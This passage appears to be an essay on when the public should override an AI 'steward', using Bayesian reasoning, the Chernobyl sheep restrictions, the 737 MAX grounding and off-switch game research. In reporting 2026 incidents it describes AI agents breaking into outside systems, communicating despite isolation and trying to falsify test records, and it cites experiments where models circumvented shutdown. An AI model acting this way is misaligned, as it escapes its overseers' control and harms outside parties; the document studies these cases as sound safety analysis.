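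A second alarm can raise the probability of failure much further if it is independent. Suppose that the engineers who work with the steward become alarmed, and then a doctors' association does. If the doctors reached their view separately and are just as reliable, the odds that the steward is failing rise tenfold again, to 200 to 98, a probability of 67 per cent. If the doctors only repeated what the engineers said, their alarm adds nothing. If there is an even chance that they copied, they would join the alarm 75 per cent of the time when the steward is failing and 52.5 per cent of the time when it is sound, so their alarm is only 1.4 times as likely when it is failing.

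| Chance that the doctors copy the engineers | How much likelier the doctors' alarm is if the steward is failing | Probability of failure after both alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | 67% |
| 1 in 10 | 3.8 times | 44% |
| 1 in 2 | 1.4 times | 23% |
| Certain | No likelier | 17% |

Even a one-in-ten chance that the second alarm was copied removes almost half of what it would have added to the probability of failure. Copying can also push that probability below 17 per cent, because it lets small rumours grow into public alarms when nothing is wrong. If sound stewards caused alarm 25 per cent of the time instead of 5, alarm would be only twice as likely under failed stewards as under sound ones, and the probability of failure after one alarm would be about 4 per cent.

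All of these inputs are invented, but the calculations show that the weight an alarm deserves depends on how often people would raise it about a sound steward and how many of those raising it reached their view independently.

Reactive theories of emotion hold that fear is a response to danger a person has already noticed, so it cannot be what reveals the danger. Díaz and Tappolet argue against these theories in *Reasons for Fear*. If they are right, people might sense a danger through fear before anyone can say what it is, and their alarm could deserve some weight even when they give poor reasons for it. That is plausible for an operator who has worked beside the steward for years and feels that it has changed, but much less plausible for people who know the steward only from the news. A hearing could start by asking alarmed people what they have seen for themselves.

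### Error or values

The calculation treats alarm as a judgment about how well the steward is working, but people may be objecting to something else. Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear* (2005) set off a long argument about this. The Cultural Cognition Project (2016), writing from the critics' side, recalls that he attributed public conflict over risk to quick, intuitive thinking. He proposed moving as much regulatory power as possible to expert agencies insulated from politics, where members would think more carefully.

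In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) replied that people's views of risk express their views of how society should be. They argued that expert cost-benefit analysis detaches the law from those views. In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) answered that this "cultural cognition" is a product of bounded rationality (the limits and shortcuts of ordinary thinking), not an alternative to it. People often adopt their group's fears through social influence, which can lead them to neglect a serious risk as easily as to become alarmed about a trivial one. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) maintained that worldviews shape experts' assessments too, and that a genuine commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing what the public thinks.

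Sunstein seems right that a worldview cannot change a steward's error rate, but his opponents seem right that people care about more than the error rate. His opponents also give the best argument against their own position, which is that leaving risk to experts may avoid a divisive and illiberal contest over whose vision of society the law endorses. A dispute over whether machines should govern could easily become such a contest.

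If Kahan and colleagues are right, though, public fear is weaker evidence, because people who dislike being governed by a machine will be alarmed whether or not it is failing. Suppose 60 per cent of the groups opposed to the steward would raise an alarm about a sound one and 90 per cent about a failing one. An alarm from such a group raises the probability of failure only from 2 to 3 per cent. If 1 per cent of supporting groups would raise an alarm about a sound steward and 30 per cent about a failing one, an alarm from one of them raises the probability from 2 to 38 per cent. The opponents' view should still count in full when a society votes on whether it wants a steward at all. An override rule could separate that question from whether the steward has a fault, so that people can object to being ruled by it without alleging a malfunction.

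### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, people who feared that AI systems would break rules and harm outsiders had documented evidence to cite. That July, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while their developer, OpenAI, was testing them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They recognised that it was outside their assigned task. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, and some looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done.

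In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. According to the test instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

Anthropic's account changed between July and September in a way that bears on how to define panic. The company at first described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that everything around them was a simulation. After a fuller study, it concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards finding a simulation, despite considerable evidence against one. Anyone who dismissed the public's worry in July because of the first explanation dismissed a fear that the fuller study later supported. There was less support for a wider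 fear. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. It also found no coordination between agents, no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned tasks.

The five alarms were not independent. One outside partner built all the tests in Anthropic's four cases, so the accidental internet access had a common source, although the models' use of that access did not. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) came out nine days after OpenAI's first disclosure, so the announcements were not independent either. The events themselves were more independent, since they involved two companies' models and one dated from January.

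The evidence is also limited because none of the systems studied was a steward. METR's team spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had to rely for much of the analysis on AI agents that it described as often unreliable. The team did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents it was investigating would have done something worse in other circumstances.

These grounds support a response aimed at the documented fault. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the company's measures, including closer monitoring, better-isolated test environments and stricter terms for outside partners. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months,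 while a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

The equivalent for a steward built on similar models would be to cut its access to systems it doesn't need, repeat its safety tests and give outside investigators its records. Replacing the underlying model might also be reasonable. In a simulated version of the worst incident, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time and two newer ones about 30 per cent, although Anthropic is cautious about how far such results apply to real conditions. The incidents alone would not justify dissolving a steward that had shown no such behaviour.

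These findings would justify more fear of an AI steward than of the systems tested. Anthropic describes the recklessness as a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and considers the narrowness reassuring. That is fair when the task is a security exercise, but a steward's task might be to prevent war or run a health system, and pursuing either narrowly could do enormous harm.

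## Deciding who may call an objection panic

An official who can dismiss an objection as panic does not have to answer it. Any rule that treats panicked objections differently from sound ones gives somebody this power, most likely the experts and officials whose judgment the objectors are questioning. A dispute over sheep in the north of England shows what can happen as a result, although nobody in it had formal power to declare an objection panic.

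### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

In May 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl reactor accident on upland Britain, including the hills of Cumbria. The sociologist Brian Wynne, in *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, drew on long interviews with hill farmers about the expert advice they received. Scientists and political leaders at first dismissed the effects of the fallout as negligible. On 20 June the government suddenly banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several areas, and scientists expected the ban to last about three weeks. Farmers could cope with that, since few of their lambs would be ready to sell before late August. After three weeks, the government extended the ban indefinitely, though over a smaller area.

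The forecast relied on studies of alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants cannot take it up. If the fells had been clay, the lambs would have eaten contaminated grass once and then recovered. But upland soil is acid peat, where caesium stays mobile, and roots kept drawing it back into the grass. The mistake became clear only over the next two years. Meanwhile, scientists advised farmers to keep their lambs, saying caesium levels would soon fall. Farmers who took the advice lost their compensation because they had not sold within the set period.

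The farmers understood hill farming, though they did not know the chemistry. When experts suggested keeping lambs longer on the cleaner valley pastures, the farmers knew there was far too little grass there. In one experiment, scientists spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on fenced plots and tested the sheep that grazed there. The farmers warned that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition behind fences. The scientists ignored them and later quietly abandoned the experiment for that reason.

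Many farmers also suspected that the caesium in their sheep came from the nearby nuclear complex now called Sellafield, not from Chernobyl, and they were only partly right. A fire there in 1957 had spread caesium over much the same hills, and the authorities had kept a good deal about it secret. Scientists answered that they could identify the source from the ratio of two caesium isotopes, which was about 2 to 1 in Chernobyl fallout and 10 to 1 in Sellafield's older material. They presented this as conclusive, but later admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl and that the rest had come from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

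According to the Food Standards Agency's *Post-Chernobyl monitoring and controls survey reports*, the restrictions covered about 9,800 holdings and more than four million sheep, and the last of them ended on 1 June 2012. In March 2012, Griffiths (2012), the Welsh health minister, reported that 327 farms in North Wales and 8 in Cumbria were still under some restriction. Restrictions forecast to last three weeks had lasted 26 years. Their length doesn't show that the lamb was dangerous, because the agency's final review found the remaining risk very low and the controls out of proportion to it.

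Wynne reads the dispute as farmers and scientists each defending a social identity. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a review in Times Higher Education, questions that interpretation. The farmers were also sometimes inconsistent, accusing the scientists both of hiding what they knew and of not knowing it. But a drafter can leave all this aside, because the forecast and the experiment failed regardless of anyone's motives.

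Scientists dismissed the farmers without having to call them hysterical, by treating them as laypeople with nothing to add. Many farmers had doubted Sellafield for years but said nothing in public, partly because their relatives and neighbours worked there, so when the doubts came out they looked like an abrupt swing from trust to hostility. A country's unspoken doubts about its steward could surface just as abruptly, and officials looking only at the speed of the change would take it for panic.

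### The verdict inside the term "moral panic"

A panel asked to certify panic would probably turn to sociology for criteria. Stanley Cohen's 1972 study of British reactions to two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers, made "moral panic" a standard term. *On the concept of moral panic* (Garland, 2008) gives the standard textbook's five features: concern, hostility towards the supposed culprits, broad consensus, a reaction out of proportion to the threat, and volatility.

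A public that had correctly discovered a dangerous fault in its steward could easily show four of these signs of panic: it would be worried, angry with the steward's makers, largely united and quick to change its mind. Only disproportion would distinguish panic from a justified reaction. Nobody can establish disproportion without knowing how dangerous the steward is, and the two sides of an override dispute disagree about that danger.

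Even with good statistics, it is hard to judge whether the public has overreacted, because the answer depends partly on the period chosen. Garland's model case is the British alarm over a series of teenage shootings in 2007, when police figures showed murder and gun crime falling. He adds in a footnote that murders had been rising over the previous two decades.

Garland also points out that outsiders apply the label "moral panic", that people almost never use it of themselves, and that the field has no category for a morally appropriate reaction. Philip Jenkins, who had written several books on moral panics, set out to debunk the one about child pornography on the internet, but found that the problem was real and neglected. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several specialists declined to use the term even though, in Garland's view, the reaction met the criteria. He thinks they were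 unwilling to debunk the reaction of people in such grief. If sympathy affects how scholars apply the label, it will affect officials too, and they will apply it most readily to people they already find tiresome.

Cohen (2011) came to acknowledge the problem in *Whose side were we on?*, which describes moral panics as inherently normative, accepts that there can be good ones, and holds that those who study them have to take sides. *The Idea of Moral Panic*, by David, Rohloff and colleagues, contrasts him with the sociologist Chas Critcher, who would consider a good moral panic a contradiction in terms. Neither usage helps someone drafting override rules, because calling an objection a moral panic already rules against it in Critcher's sense, and in Cohen's leaves open whether anyone should discount it.

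### Scares that came and went

There is a respectable case on the other side, since people have raised similar alarms about one new technology after another, and most of those alarms now look silly. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) begins with a paediatrician who studied hundreds of American children in 1941 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. In 1954 a psychiatrist blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and his work helped bring in restrictive laws. Later alarms were about television, video games and social media.

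Orben describes a cycle of four stages. The public starts to worry about a technology. Politicians take up the worry and pass it to scientists. The scientists, who lack a shared theory, start over with the questions their predecessors asked about the last technology. Before they have useful answers, a newer technology arrives and the worry moves to it. On her account, evidence settled none of these concerns.

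Thierer (2013) argues in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* that fear appeals lead to needless regulation and that societies do better to learn and adapt as problems appear. He was writing from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. He tests fear appeals by asking whether evidence supports the feared link, whether something else could explain the harm, and whether a milder remedy would do. These are also good questions to ask anyone who wants to dissolve a steward.

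Given this history, a drafter should expect some false alarms, but can't use it to tell which alarms are false. Orben's cases are mostly about children's leisure, and a list of alarms about asbestos and leaded petrol would give a very different impression. A worry that fades unanswered may still have been correct. One of Thierer's examples of a fear appeal starts from the premise that cyber-attacks will become more sophisticated until one is catastrophic. After the agent break-ins of 2026, the claim that attacks will become more sophisticated is hard to dismiss. Orben also cites a warning from David Collingridge, a writer on the control of technology, that by the time a technology's unwanted effects are plain, it is difficult and expensive to control. A society that waited for a scare about its steward to blow over could face the same problem.

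### Fear-mongers and the complacent

Both accusations are already common in arguments about AI. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay on optimism and "appropriate fear". He compared AI to a shape in a dark bedroom that turns out to be a real creature when the light goes on, and wrote that some people were spending heavily to persuade the public that AI was only a tool. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, replied on social media that Anthropic was using "fear-mongering" to get regulation that suited it. Sacks was a technology investor and opposed the kind of state AI laws that Anthropic had supported. Anthropic sells AI and could gain from rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

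In January 2026 Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most AI systems run on, complained in a podcast interview that respected people had done damage by spreading a "doomer" narrative. The same month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained of complacency in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that politicians had turned from AI's risks to its opportunities even though real danger was considerably closer than in 2023. Amodei's company had been accused of fear-mongering the previous October, but in the same essay he distanced his warnings from other people's by warning against "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way.

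All four men had money or policy at stake. That is a reason to check their claims, but a rule that excluded objections from anyone with a stake would exclude most of the people who know these systems well.

### A certifying body, a neutral procedure or the steward itself

One way to build the filter is to appoint a panel that decides which objections are panic and sends those down a slower route. The panel could have real expertise, and it would spare the public a full procedure for every rumour. But it would do worst on faults its experts had not imagined, as the scientists did with peat. Suppose it lets through 80 per cent of warranted overrides when the fault is familiar, 20 per cent when it is not, and 20 per cent of panicked overrides. Its separating power is then 4 for familiar faults and 1 for unfamiliar ones, which may well be more dangerous. Cohen also wrote about denial, meaning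 a society's refusal to face something disturbing, and a panel that can certify panic but not denial has no way to correct a complacent government.

A content-neutral procedure puts every proposed override through the same steps, whatever people's reasons for wanting it, so nobody has the power to label an objection panic. But it delays sound objections as long as foolish ones, and a procedure can apply the same rules to everyone and still favour one side. When the Cumbrian farmers claimed compensation, officials wanted dates, proofs and signatures, which suited a ministry but not people who ran their farms informally. A neutral rule for overrides should therefore accept oral and confidential evidence. It should also require whoever runs the steward to answer each specific objection in writing. That duty might have saved the bentonite experiment, and it can be applied without a theory of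 panic. For most purposes this seems the best of the three designs.

The remaining option is to let the steward judge whether an override is sound. If it understands its own workings better than anyone else does, it may be the best judge available of faults that leave its judgment intact. But if its judgment is faulty, it may block the corrections people need. Suppose a sound steward blocks 90 per cent of panicked overrides, and a failing one, equally sure of itself, blocks 90 per cent of warranted ones. The separating power is then 1, meaning that warranted overrides get through no more often than panicked ones.

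Anthropic has chosen nearly the opposite for its current models. Under the constitution it published in January 2026, Claude may object openly and refuse work it considers wrong, but it may not lie, sabotage or try to escape to prevent legitimate correction or shutdown. If someone stole the model, or if Anthropic's official processes engaged in extreme misconduct, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive, but still not resist shutdown.

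One objection is that a steward built this way obeys bad overrides as readily as good ones. If a frightened parliament voted to switch off a sound steward that was preventing a war, the steward would say the vote was a mistake and then switch off. Anthropic accepts that Claude will hold back even when resisting would be right, because people cannot yet verify an AI's values and reasoning well enough to trust it to decide when to resist. Anthropic has an interest in this arrangement, since Claude mostly defers to it, but that interest does not affect whether the argument is sound.

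Deference separates panic from considered judgment no better than self-judgment does, because it lets both through and so also has a separating power of 1. But under deference, humans do the sorting through their own override rule, which people can inspect and amend. The steward would still have to judge whether an order was legitimate, but a drafter can keep that question narrow by letting it check that the required bodies voted and that the count was right, but not whether the voters were calm. The steward may also argue its case, although a superintelligence's arguments could sway a vote more than anyone else's.

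### Checks on an objection

Wynne ends his study with a table of the criteria by which laypeople judge experts, such as whether the experts' predictions work and whether they admit mistakes. With Thierer's questions for the alarmed, it yields some checks that a drafter can write into the rule:

- **Does the objection name a failure that someone could test for?** "Fenced sheep will lose condition" does, and a few weeks would have settled it. "They are hiding something" does not yet, so officials should ask what the objector would expect to find.
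- **Have the reassurances been right so far?** By mid-July 1986 the officials had been wrong twice, about the effects and then about the three weeks. Their next forecast deserved less trust.
- **Did the experts test the steward in conditions like the ones the objector describes?** A clean record on clay says little about peat.
- **Do the objectors know something first-hand that the assessors do not?** If so, the assessors should hear from them before designing any test.
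- **Would a milder remedy deal with the fault?** If it would, the objection supports that remedy and not yet dissolution.
- **Who would be embarrassed if the objection were right?** Those people should give evidence, but they should not decide how seriously to take it.

Officials should use the answers to decide what to investigate first, but never to refuse anyone a hearing. An objection can fail the testing check through no fault of the objector. The Cumbrian farmers asked the agriculture ministry for caesium readings taken on the fell tops before the Chernobyl accident, which would have tested its assurance that there had been no significant contamination. The ministry referred them to a document that contained only later data, and then to readings from the lowland coast. If the steward or its operator controls the evidence that would settle an objection, the rule should set a deadline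 for producing it and count a missed deadline against the operator.

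## Weighing a mistaken override against a late one

Even after hearing every objection and testing what they can, officials will usually be unsure whether the steward is failing. How sure they need to be before they act depends on how much harm a mistaken override would do compared with a late one.

### How sure is sure enough

Let *p* be the probability that the steward is failing, *M* the cost of a mistaken override and *L* the cost of a missed one. An override does harm only if the steward is sound, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *M*. Leaving the steward in place does harm only if it is failing, so the expected cost of that is *p* × *L*. People should override when the second figure is larger, which is when

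*p* / (1 − *p*) > *M* / *L*

If a missed override does 20 times as much harm as a mistaken one, an override is justified when the odds that the steward is failing exceed 1 to 20, a probability of about 5 per cent.

In the earlier example of 1,000 stewards, 10 of the 59 alarms concerned failing stewards. If a mistaken override does 1 unit of harm and a missed one does 20, overriding after every alarm does 49 units of harm and ignoring every alarm does 200. The right policy is to override each time, although five in six of those overrides will be mistaken. A country that did this would repeatedly remove sound stewards, and outsiders would probably call it hysterical. A record of mostly mistaken overrides is therefore weak evidence of panic.

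Suppose the steward is the night watchman, and removing it would restart an arms race that nobody could stop again. If a mistaken override does 20 units of harm and a missed one does 1, overriding after every alarm does 980 units of harm, compared with 10 for ignoring them all. The threshold for overriding rises to about 95 per cent. Two independent alarms brought the probability of failure to 67 per cent, which is well below that threshold, and a third of the same quality would barely exceed it. If both mistakes would be equally disastrous, the threshold is 50 per cent, however large the disaster, because only the ratio of the harms matters.

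The formula assumes that an override works. If only half of the attempts to remove a failing steward succeed, each attempt prevents half of the loss on average, and the threshold in the first example rises from 5 to about 9 per cent. *M* also depends on the remedy. Taking one hospital network away from the steward does much less harm than dissolving the whole arrangement, so it needs less evidence, and an interim suspension may need less still. A single standard of proof for every remedy will therefore be too strict for small remedies or too lax for large ones.

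People will disagree about the costs as well as the probability. Someone who objects to being governed by a machine at all may count the removal of a sound steward as a gain. For that person, *M* is negative, and they should favour an override whatever the evidence of failure. The formula can't settle that disagreement, but it shows that more evidence about the steward's performance won't either.

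### What a delay costs

The threshold applies to a choice between acting now and not acting at all. Most filters offer a third option, acting later. Waiting gives a panic time to pass, but it also gives a failing steward time to become impossible to correct, for example by making itself indispensable or gaining control of the systems people would use to remove it.

Suppose people can still correct a failing steward, but each day there is a 1 per cent chance that it becomes uncorrectable. The chance that they can still correct it after 30 days is 0.99^30, or about 74 per cent, so a 30-day wait carries about a 26 per cent chance of losing the ability to correct it. In general, if the daily chance is *h* and the wait is *d* days, the chance of losing that ability is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*d*.

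A delay pays when the mistaken overrides it averts are worth more than the corrections it loses. If *a* is the share of mistaken overrides that people abandon during the wait, a delay beats an immediate override when

(1 − *p*) × *a* × *M* > *p* × [1 − (1 − *h*)^*d*] × *L*

With the 59 alarms, and a missed override again costing 20 times as much as a mistaken one, the results are as follows.

| Length of delay | Corrections lost | Share of mistaken overrides that the delay must avert |
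|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1% | 4% |
| 7 days | 7% | 28% |
| 14 days | 13% | 54% |
| 30 days | 26% | 106%, which is impossible |

On these figures, a 30-day delay would do more harm than good even if it averted every mistaken override. A one-week delay could easily be worthwhile. But the table does not account for warranted overrides that lapse because their supporters tire or lose heart while waiting. If a tenth of them lapse during the week, the delay must avert 66 per cent of mistaken overrides to be worthwhile, up from 28 per cent.

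With the losses reversed, a 30-day delay after one alarm is worthwhile if it averts at least 0.3 per cent of mistaken overrides, but it isn't sufficient. Even if it averted 90 per cent of them, the overrides that went ahead would still cause a loss of about 98 units, compared with 10 for doing nothing. A drafter who believes that removing a sound steward is the irreversible disaster needs an inquiry that can raise the probability that the steward has failed above 95 per cent, which a waiting period does not provide.

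When the evidence is exactly at the threshold for an override, a delay is worthwhile if it prevents a larger share of mistaken overrides than the share of corrections it loses, regardless of how harmful each kind of error is. As the evidence of failure gets stronger, the delay has to prevent more mistaken overrides to be worthwhile, so a fixed waiting period does the most harm when that evidence is strongest.

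This analysis leaves out the harm a failing steward does each day while people wait, which is a reason against delay even if they can always remove it later. It also assumes that the daily risk is constant. If a steward were steadily gaining control, it would become harder to correct each week, so an early delay would be less dangerous than a late one of the same length.

### Option value, claimed by both sides

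People who make a choice they cannot undo lose what economists call option value, the extra value of keeping the choice open. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land before anyone knew how valuable the land or the development would be. They showed that someone who expects to learn more should demand a higher return from an irreversible choice than from a reversible one, even if that person doesn't mind risk. Their version of option value is usually called quasi-option value.

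Suppose a dam has a 60 per cent chance of gaining a region 30 million dollars and a 40 per cent chance of losing it 40 million. Building it now is worth 2 million on average. If the region could first find out whether the dam would make money, and build only if it would, the project would be worth 18 million on average. Waiting is therefore worth an extra 16 million, minus the cost of the delay.

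The steward's defenders can say that dissolving it is like building the dam. People could still dissolve it next year if the evidence got worse, but they might never be able to rebuild it, especially if its creation depended on a rare agreement between rival powers. Its critics can reply that leaving it in place is the irreversible step. If a failing steward has a 1 per cent chance each day of becoming impossible to correct, it has only about a 3 per cent chance of still being correctable after a year, so the option to dissolve it then would be almost worthless.

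Both arguments are valid, and which one applies depends on the particular steward. The critics have the better case if people could restart it within a month of switching it off, while its defenders have the better case if it has no control over the means of its removal. In the worst case neither choice is reversible, so option value gives no reason to prefer either.

Keeping a choice open is also useful only if people will learn something and then act on it. A month of waiting has no option value if nobody investigates the steward, even if everyone is calm by the end. Conitzer points out in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that human control over shutdown requires people to judge the system well and act on that judgment, and that they may be tempted to keep enjoying its benefits instead. A public that gave in to that temptation would miss the chance to override the steward even if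 the steward did not resist.

### Whether the steward would let people decide

The 1 per cent daily risk was an assumption. The real figure depends partly on whether the steward has anything to gain from staying correctable. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a simple version of that question. A robot wants to do whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the human to approve it or switch the robot off. The plan is worth some amount *U* to the human, which may be negative, and switching off is worth zero.

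If the human is rational, she approves the plan exactly when *U* is not negative. The robot then never loses by waiting, because she stops only the plans that would have hurt her. If the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives. This holds even if the robot is almost sure of its plan, although it then has little to gain.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that she approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If Rob instead thinks the value lies between −10 and 90,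 booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5.

Now suppose that Alice never approves a bad booking but sometimes panics and rejects a good one. Asking her becomes less valuable as she panics more often.

| Chance that Alice rejects a good plan | Value of asking if Rob is unsure (acting alone: 10) | Value of asking if Rob is confident (acting alone: 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18 | 40.5 |
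| 1% | 17.8 | 40.1 |
| 5% | 17.1 | 38.5 |
| 20% | 14.4 | 32.4 |
| 50% | 9 | 20.3 |

The unsure assistant keeps asking until she rejects about 44 per cent of good plans, while the confident one stops asking when she rejects just over 1 per cent. Neth gets a similar figure, about 1.2 per cent, for a human who errs in both directions. A steward that calculated this way would have more reason to respect an override rule if the rule screened out panic. This is an argument for filters, which Ulysses' crew never needed. But the filter would have to be very good, because the confident assistant still wouldn't ask if the panic rate fell from 20 to 5 per cent.

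Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derived a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its gain from waiting is

σ² × (how strongly the human's approval responds to *U*) − |μ| × (chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term is what the robot learns from the human, and the second is what it would lose if her decisions were random. If people pressed the switch as often for good plans as for bad ones, the first term would be zero and the robot would have no reason to preserve the switch. A steward would likewise have no reason to preserve an override rule with a separating power of 1.

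Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot less confident than its evidence warrants does less good for the human, so making the steward very unsure of itself has a drawback. Their example of someone who should not have an off switch is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car. A steward far more capable than people might come to see every electorate as being like that toddler.

Later work has mostly made the result look more fragile. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to arbitrary kinds of human irrationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) modelled a human who has trouble telling close options apart, and confirmed that an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. Neth adds that Rob could learn from Alice's answer without deferring to it, and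 that he does at least as well by ignoring her answer after hearing it when he is confident enough and she is unreliable enough. Whether a steward defers therefore depends on what it believed at the start. A steward that began with badly mistaken beliefs about human interests might be the most certain that an override was a panic.

The steward's knowledge also matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models a human and an AI that have different information. In one example, an AI has code for deleting a user's files and knows which version of the operating system the code suits, but only the user knows which version she has. If the AI always asks first, the pair earn 1 point on average. If it runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, which would crash her computer if it failed, they earn 1.75. The AI is therefore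 sometimes right to bypass even a perfectly rational human. If it knows everything she knows, it never needs to ask. Giving the human more information can also make the AI defer less, so publishing more about a steward's work would not necessarily make the steward more willing to accept a veto.

The result's most basic limit, as *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out, is that it covers only an AI that is already trying to serve human interests, and building one is an unsolved problem. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers an AI that regards its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected. To such an AI, a possible override is only a threat to its goal. If that goal is human welfare, the AI has a reason not to harm people, but it can make an override less likely without harming anyone. The public could formally keep a veto but never use it. Clark accepts that nobody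 knows how common such AIs will be.

These problems are a reason to build deference into the steward directly, as Anthropic has tried to do with Claude, rather than leave it to the steward's own calculation. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a set of goals that guarantees deference in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game.

Experiments do not yet give a drafter a number to use for the daily risk. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews the most thorough study of whether AI models resist shutdown. In that study, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the instructions told them to allow it, the rate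 fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. A Google DeepMind team then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that this is weak evidence about catastrophes, since nothing in the task was harmful, and adds that existing technical fixes reduce performance considerably. That seems fair, and newer models have since replaced all three, but none of this shows that the daily risk is low.

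### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators have made this kind of decision about automated systems before. On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had led the aircraft's flight-control software, MCAS, to push its nose down. On 7 November the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to remind pilots how to recover from such a dive, but it did not ground the 737 MAX.

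On 3 December the FAA completed a risk analysis that predicted about 15 more fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if Boeing did not fix MCAS, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more. In February the FAA's head of safety described the first crash to two members of Congress as a "one-off". On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed, this time in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

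The FAA's prediction of 15 crashes covered the life of the 737 Max fleet, but its decision about grounding concerned only the seven months before the fix. If the risk is spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and the 30-year fleet life given in the committee's report, it comes to one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft flying for seven months would add up to some 230 aircraft-years, so the chance of another crash before the fix was about 2.4 per cent, with roughly five expected deaths. (Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives a lifetime of 45 years, which would make the risk lower still.) A regulator who trusted the analysis could reasonably have hesitated to ground the fleet over a risk of that size.

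The analysis was flawed because it assumed that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly. One of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and called the result catastrophic, and the committee's staff found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this. On 12 March, two days after the second crash, an FAA engineer drafted a new estimate. The reporter David Shepardson, citing the transport department's inspector general, writes that it put the risk at over 13 times the agency's guideline, and that an official took it to mean a 25 per cent chance of an accident within 60 days. That is about 40 times the daily risk implied by the December figures. Some of the increase is hindsight, because the engineer knew about the second crash.

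That evening the FAA said it still had no basis for grounding the aircraft, although China, Britain, Australia and several other countries had already done so. It changed its mind the next day, when Boeing showed officials that the two flights had followed similar paths and that wreckage from the second pointed to MCAS. The other countries were right to ground the aircraft, and they did so before the evidence that persuaded the FAA was available. An observer judging by speed would have called their regulators panicky and the FAA's decision considered.

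The FAA defended the earlier decision by telling FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, that other analyses had supported the November order, and Boeing said its own analysis agreed with the FAA's. But their agreement adds little if both analyses rest on the same assumption about pilots. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) recommends considering the range of uncertainty around such an estimate as well as the estimate itself. If the whole range is above the guideline, the decision is clear, but if it straddles the guideline, we don't know enough to decide. The same can happen with a steward. In the earlier calculations, one alarm implied a 17 per cent chance of failure if false alarms were rare and 4 per cent if they were common, so the range would straddle a threshold of 5 per cent.

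The case shows the harm that waiting can do, but not how often it does harm, because Congress doesn't write reports about the times a regulator waited and nothing happened. Grounding an aircraft is also easier to undo than dissolving a steward. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), the agency lifted its grounding order on 18 November 2020, after 20 months of software tests, audits and trial flights, including one flown by its administrator.

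### A restriction that outlasted its purpose

Britain's restrictions on sheep after Chernobyl erred in the other direction. The first ban was a reasonable response to real contamination, but keeping the controls for 26 years was an overreaction, because they became out of proportion to the remaining risk.

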